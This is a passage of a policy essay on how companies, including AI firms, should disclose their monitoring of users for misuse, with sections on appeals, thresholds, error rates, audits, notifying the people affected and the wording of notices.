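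But the participants never learned whether their appeals had succeeded, and an appeal is useful mainly because it can succeed. The San Francisco father gained nothing from his appeal to Google. Companies should offer appeals so that they can correct mistakes, but they shouldn't expect much goodwill from people who haven't used them.

### What each kind of disclosure has achieved

Announcing a system before launch has provoked more protest than any other form of disclosure. But it also helps users, because critics can find real faults while the company can still fix them, as happened at Discord. Early notice works best when the company is still willing to change the design, since asking for comments on a final design will only annoy people.

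A published threshold helps people judge whether the system could affect them. Apple's threshold of 30 matches was the most reassuring fact about its system, because hardly anyone has 30 known abuse images by accident. But Apple disclosed it only after opponents had made up their minds. A verbal threshold, such as OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk", is less useful than a numerical one. Short anonymised examples would make a verbal threshold clearer, as long as they include cases the company decided not to report.

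Counts can correct exaggerated fears, but a count without an error rate reassures few people. OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals in a quarter can be read as 200 prevented attacks or 200 pointless police visits. The American courts' annual report on wiretaps is a better model. It gives the number of orders, the share of intercepted conversations that were incriminating, and the resulting arrests and convictions. AI companies could publish similar figures if the police told them the results of referrals. On their own, they could also publish how many conversations their staff read, which probably matters most to ordinary users, whose chance of a referral is close to zero.

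Publishing error rates will also give critics evidence to use against monitoring. Opponents of the EU's scanning law rely heavily on the Irish and German figures for mistaken reports. This hurts supporters of scanning, but the debate is better for having those figures. Companies and police forces can also use them to identify what to fix.

An outside audit can miss serious problems if its scope is too narrow. An agreement with American regulators required Facebook to have its privacy practices checked every two years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's controls were working effectively in a period that ended in early 2017, more than a year after the company had learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. Critics also found a gap in the audit of Anthropic's Clio. An auditor who chooses the tests, publishes the results and doesn't depend on the company for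 future work would be more convincing. Most users will never read the report, so an audit mainly persuades the journalists and experts whom other people listen to, who are also the people who start a backlash.

Telling the person affected improves fairness the most. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they remove someone's post or suspend an account, and to say whether they used automated tools. Telling someone about a police referral is harder, because an immediate warning could help a dangerous person hide evidence or attack sooner. Under American wiretap law, courts generally have to notify the target within 90 days after a wiretap ends, unless a judge agrees to a delay. AI companies could likewise tell users about a referral some months later, if the police don't object. Someone reported by mistake could then ask the company and the police to correct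 their records.

### The case against disclosure

Some managers will reasonably conclude from Apple's experience that disclosure causes the backlash it is meant to prevent. A company that says nothing usually avoids complaints in the short run.

But a company that doesn't disclose its monitoring can't cite a lack of complaints as evidence that users consent to it. If a critic then accuses the company of spying, its users will be hearing about the monitoring for the first time. The company would be in a stronger position if they had already been told and had kept using the product.

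Companies can also choose when and where to disclose monitoring. People signing up for a service expect to hear about its rules, unlike readers of a post about mental health. Explaining the monitoring at sign-up, with a reminder when the rules change, would surprise fewer users than silence or an occasional blog post. This is an inference from the cases, as nobody has compared these approaches in an experiment on misuse monitoring.

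Disclosure can also help abusers, but the risk depends on what is disclosed. A collector who knew about Apple's threshold could have stayed under it by keeping only 29 images. Someone who knew which phrases trigger a classifier could avoid them. But criminals gain almost nothing from learning that staff read flagged chats, how many people a company refers, how often it is wrong or how to appeal. A company can publish all of this while keeping its detection rules secret, and let an auditor examine those rules.

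Being open about monitoring can also deter harmful searches. Pornhub, a pornography site, tried showing British users a warning and an offer of help when they searched for terms linked to child abuse. Researchers at the University of Tasmania found that such searches fell during the trial. Some of those users may have searched elsewhere, but telling them that their searches had been detected did not make the problem on the site worse.

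### Wording that informs and wording that soothes

Reassuring words can work even if they contain no information, which makes them tempting to use. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people meal recommendations from a program. People who received empty explanations that only sounded like reasons trusted the program about as much as those who received real ones. The study was tiny and little was at stake, but it suggests that trust is a poor measure of how good an explanation is.

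A better measure is whether readers can predict what will happen to them. After reading an explanation, they should be able to say whether software checks everything they write, when a person might read it, what would make the company call the police, and whether they would find out and could object. A company could ask a few hundred users these questions and publish how many answered correctly.

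By that measure, "we take your privacy seriously" is useless, and "a small, trained team" is only slightly better. The label "privacy-preserving" for Anthropic's Clio may be accurate but still misleading, and so may OpenAI's statement that it looks for patterns rather than single exchanges.

An informative notice would be less comfortable to read. In it, the company might tell users that software checks every message, that staff read about one conversation in 50,000, and that it reported 200 people to the police last quarter, 60 of whom turned out to be harmless. All of these numbers except the 200 are invented. Some users would leave after reading the notice, and journalists would quote the figure of 60, but nobody could later accuse the company of hiding its monitoring.
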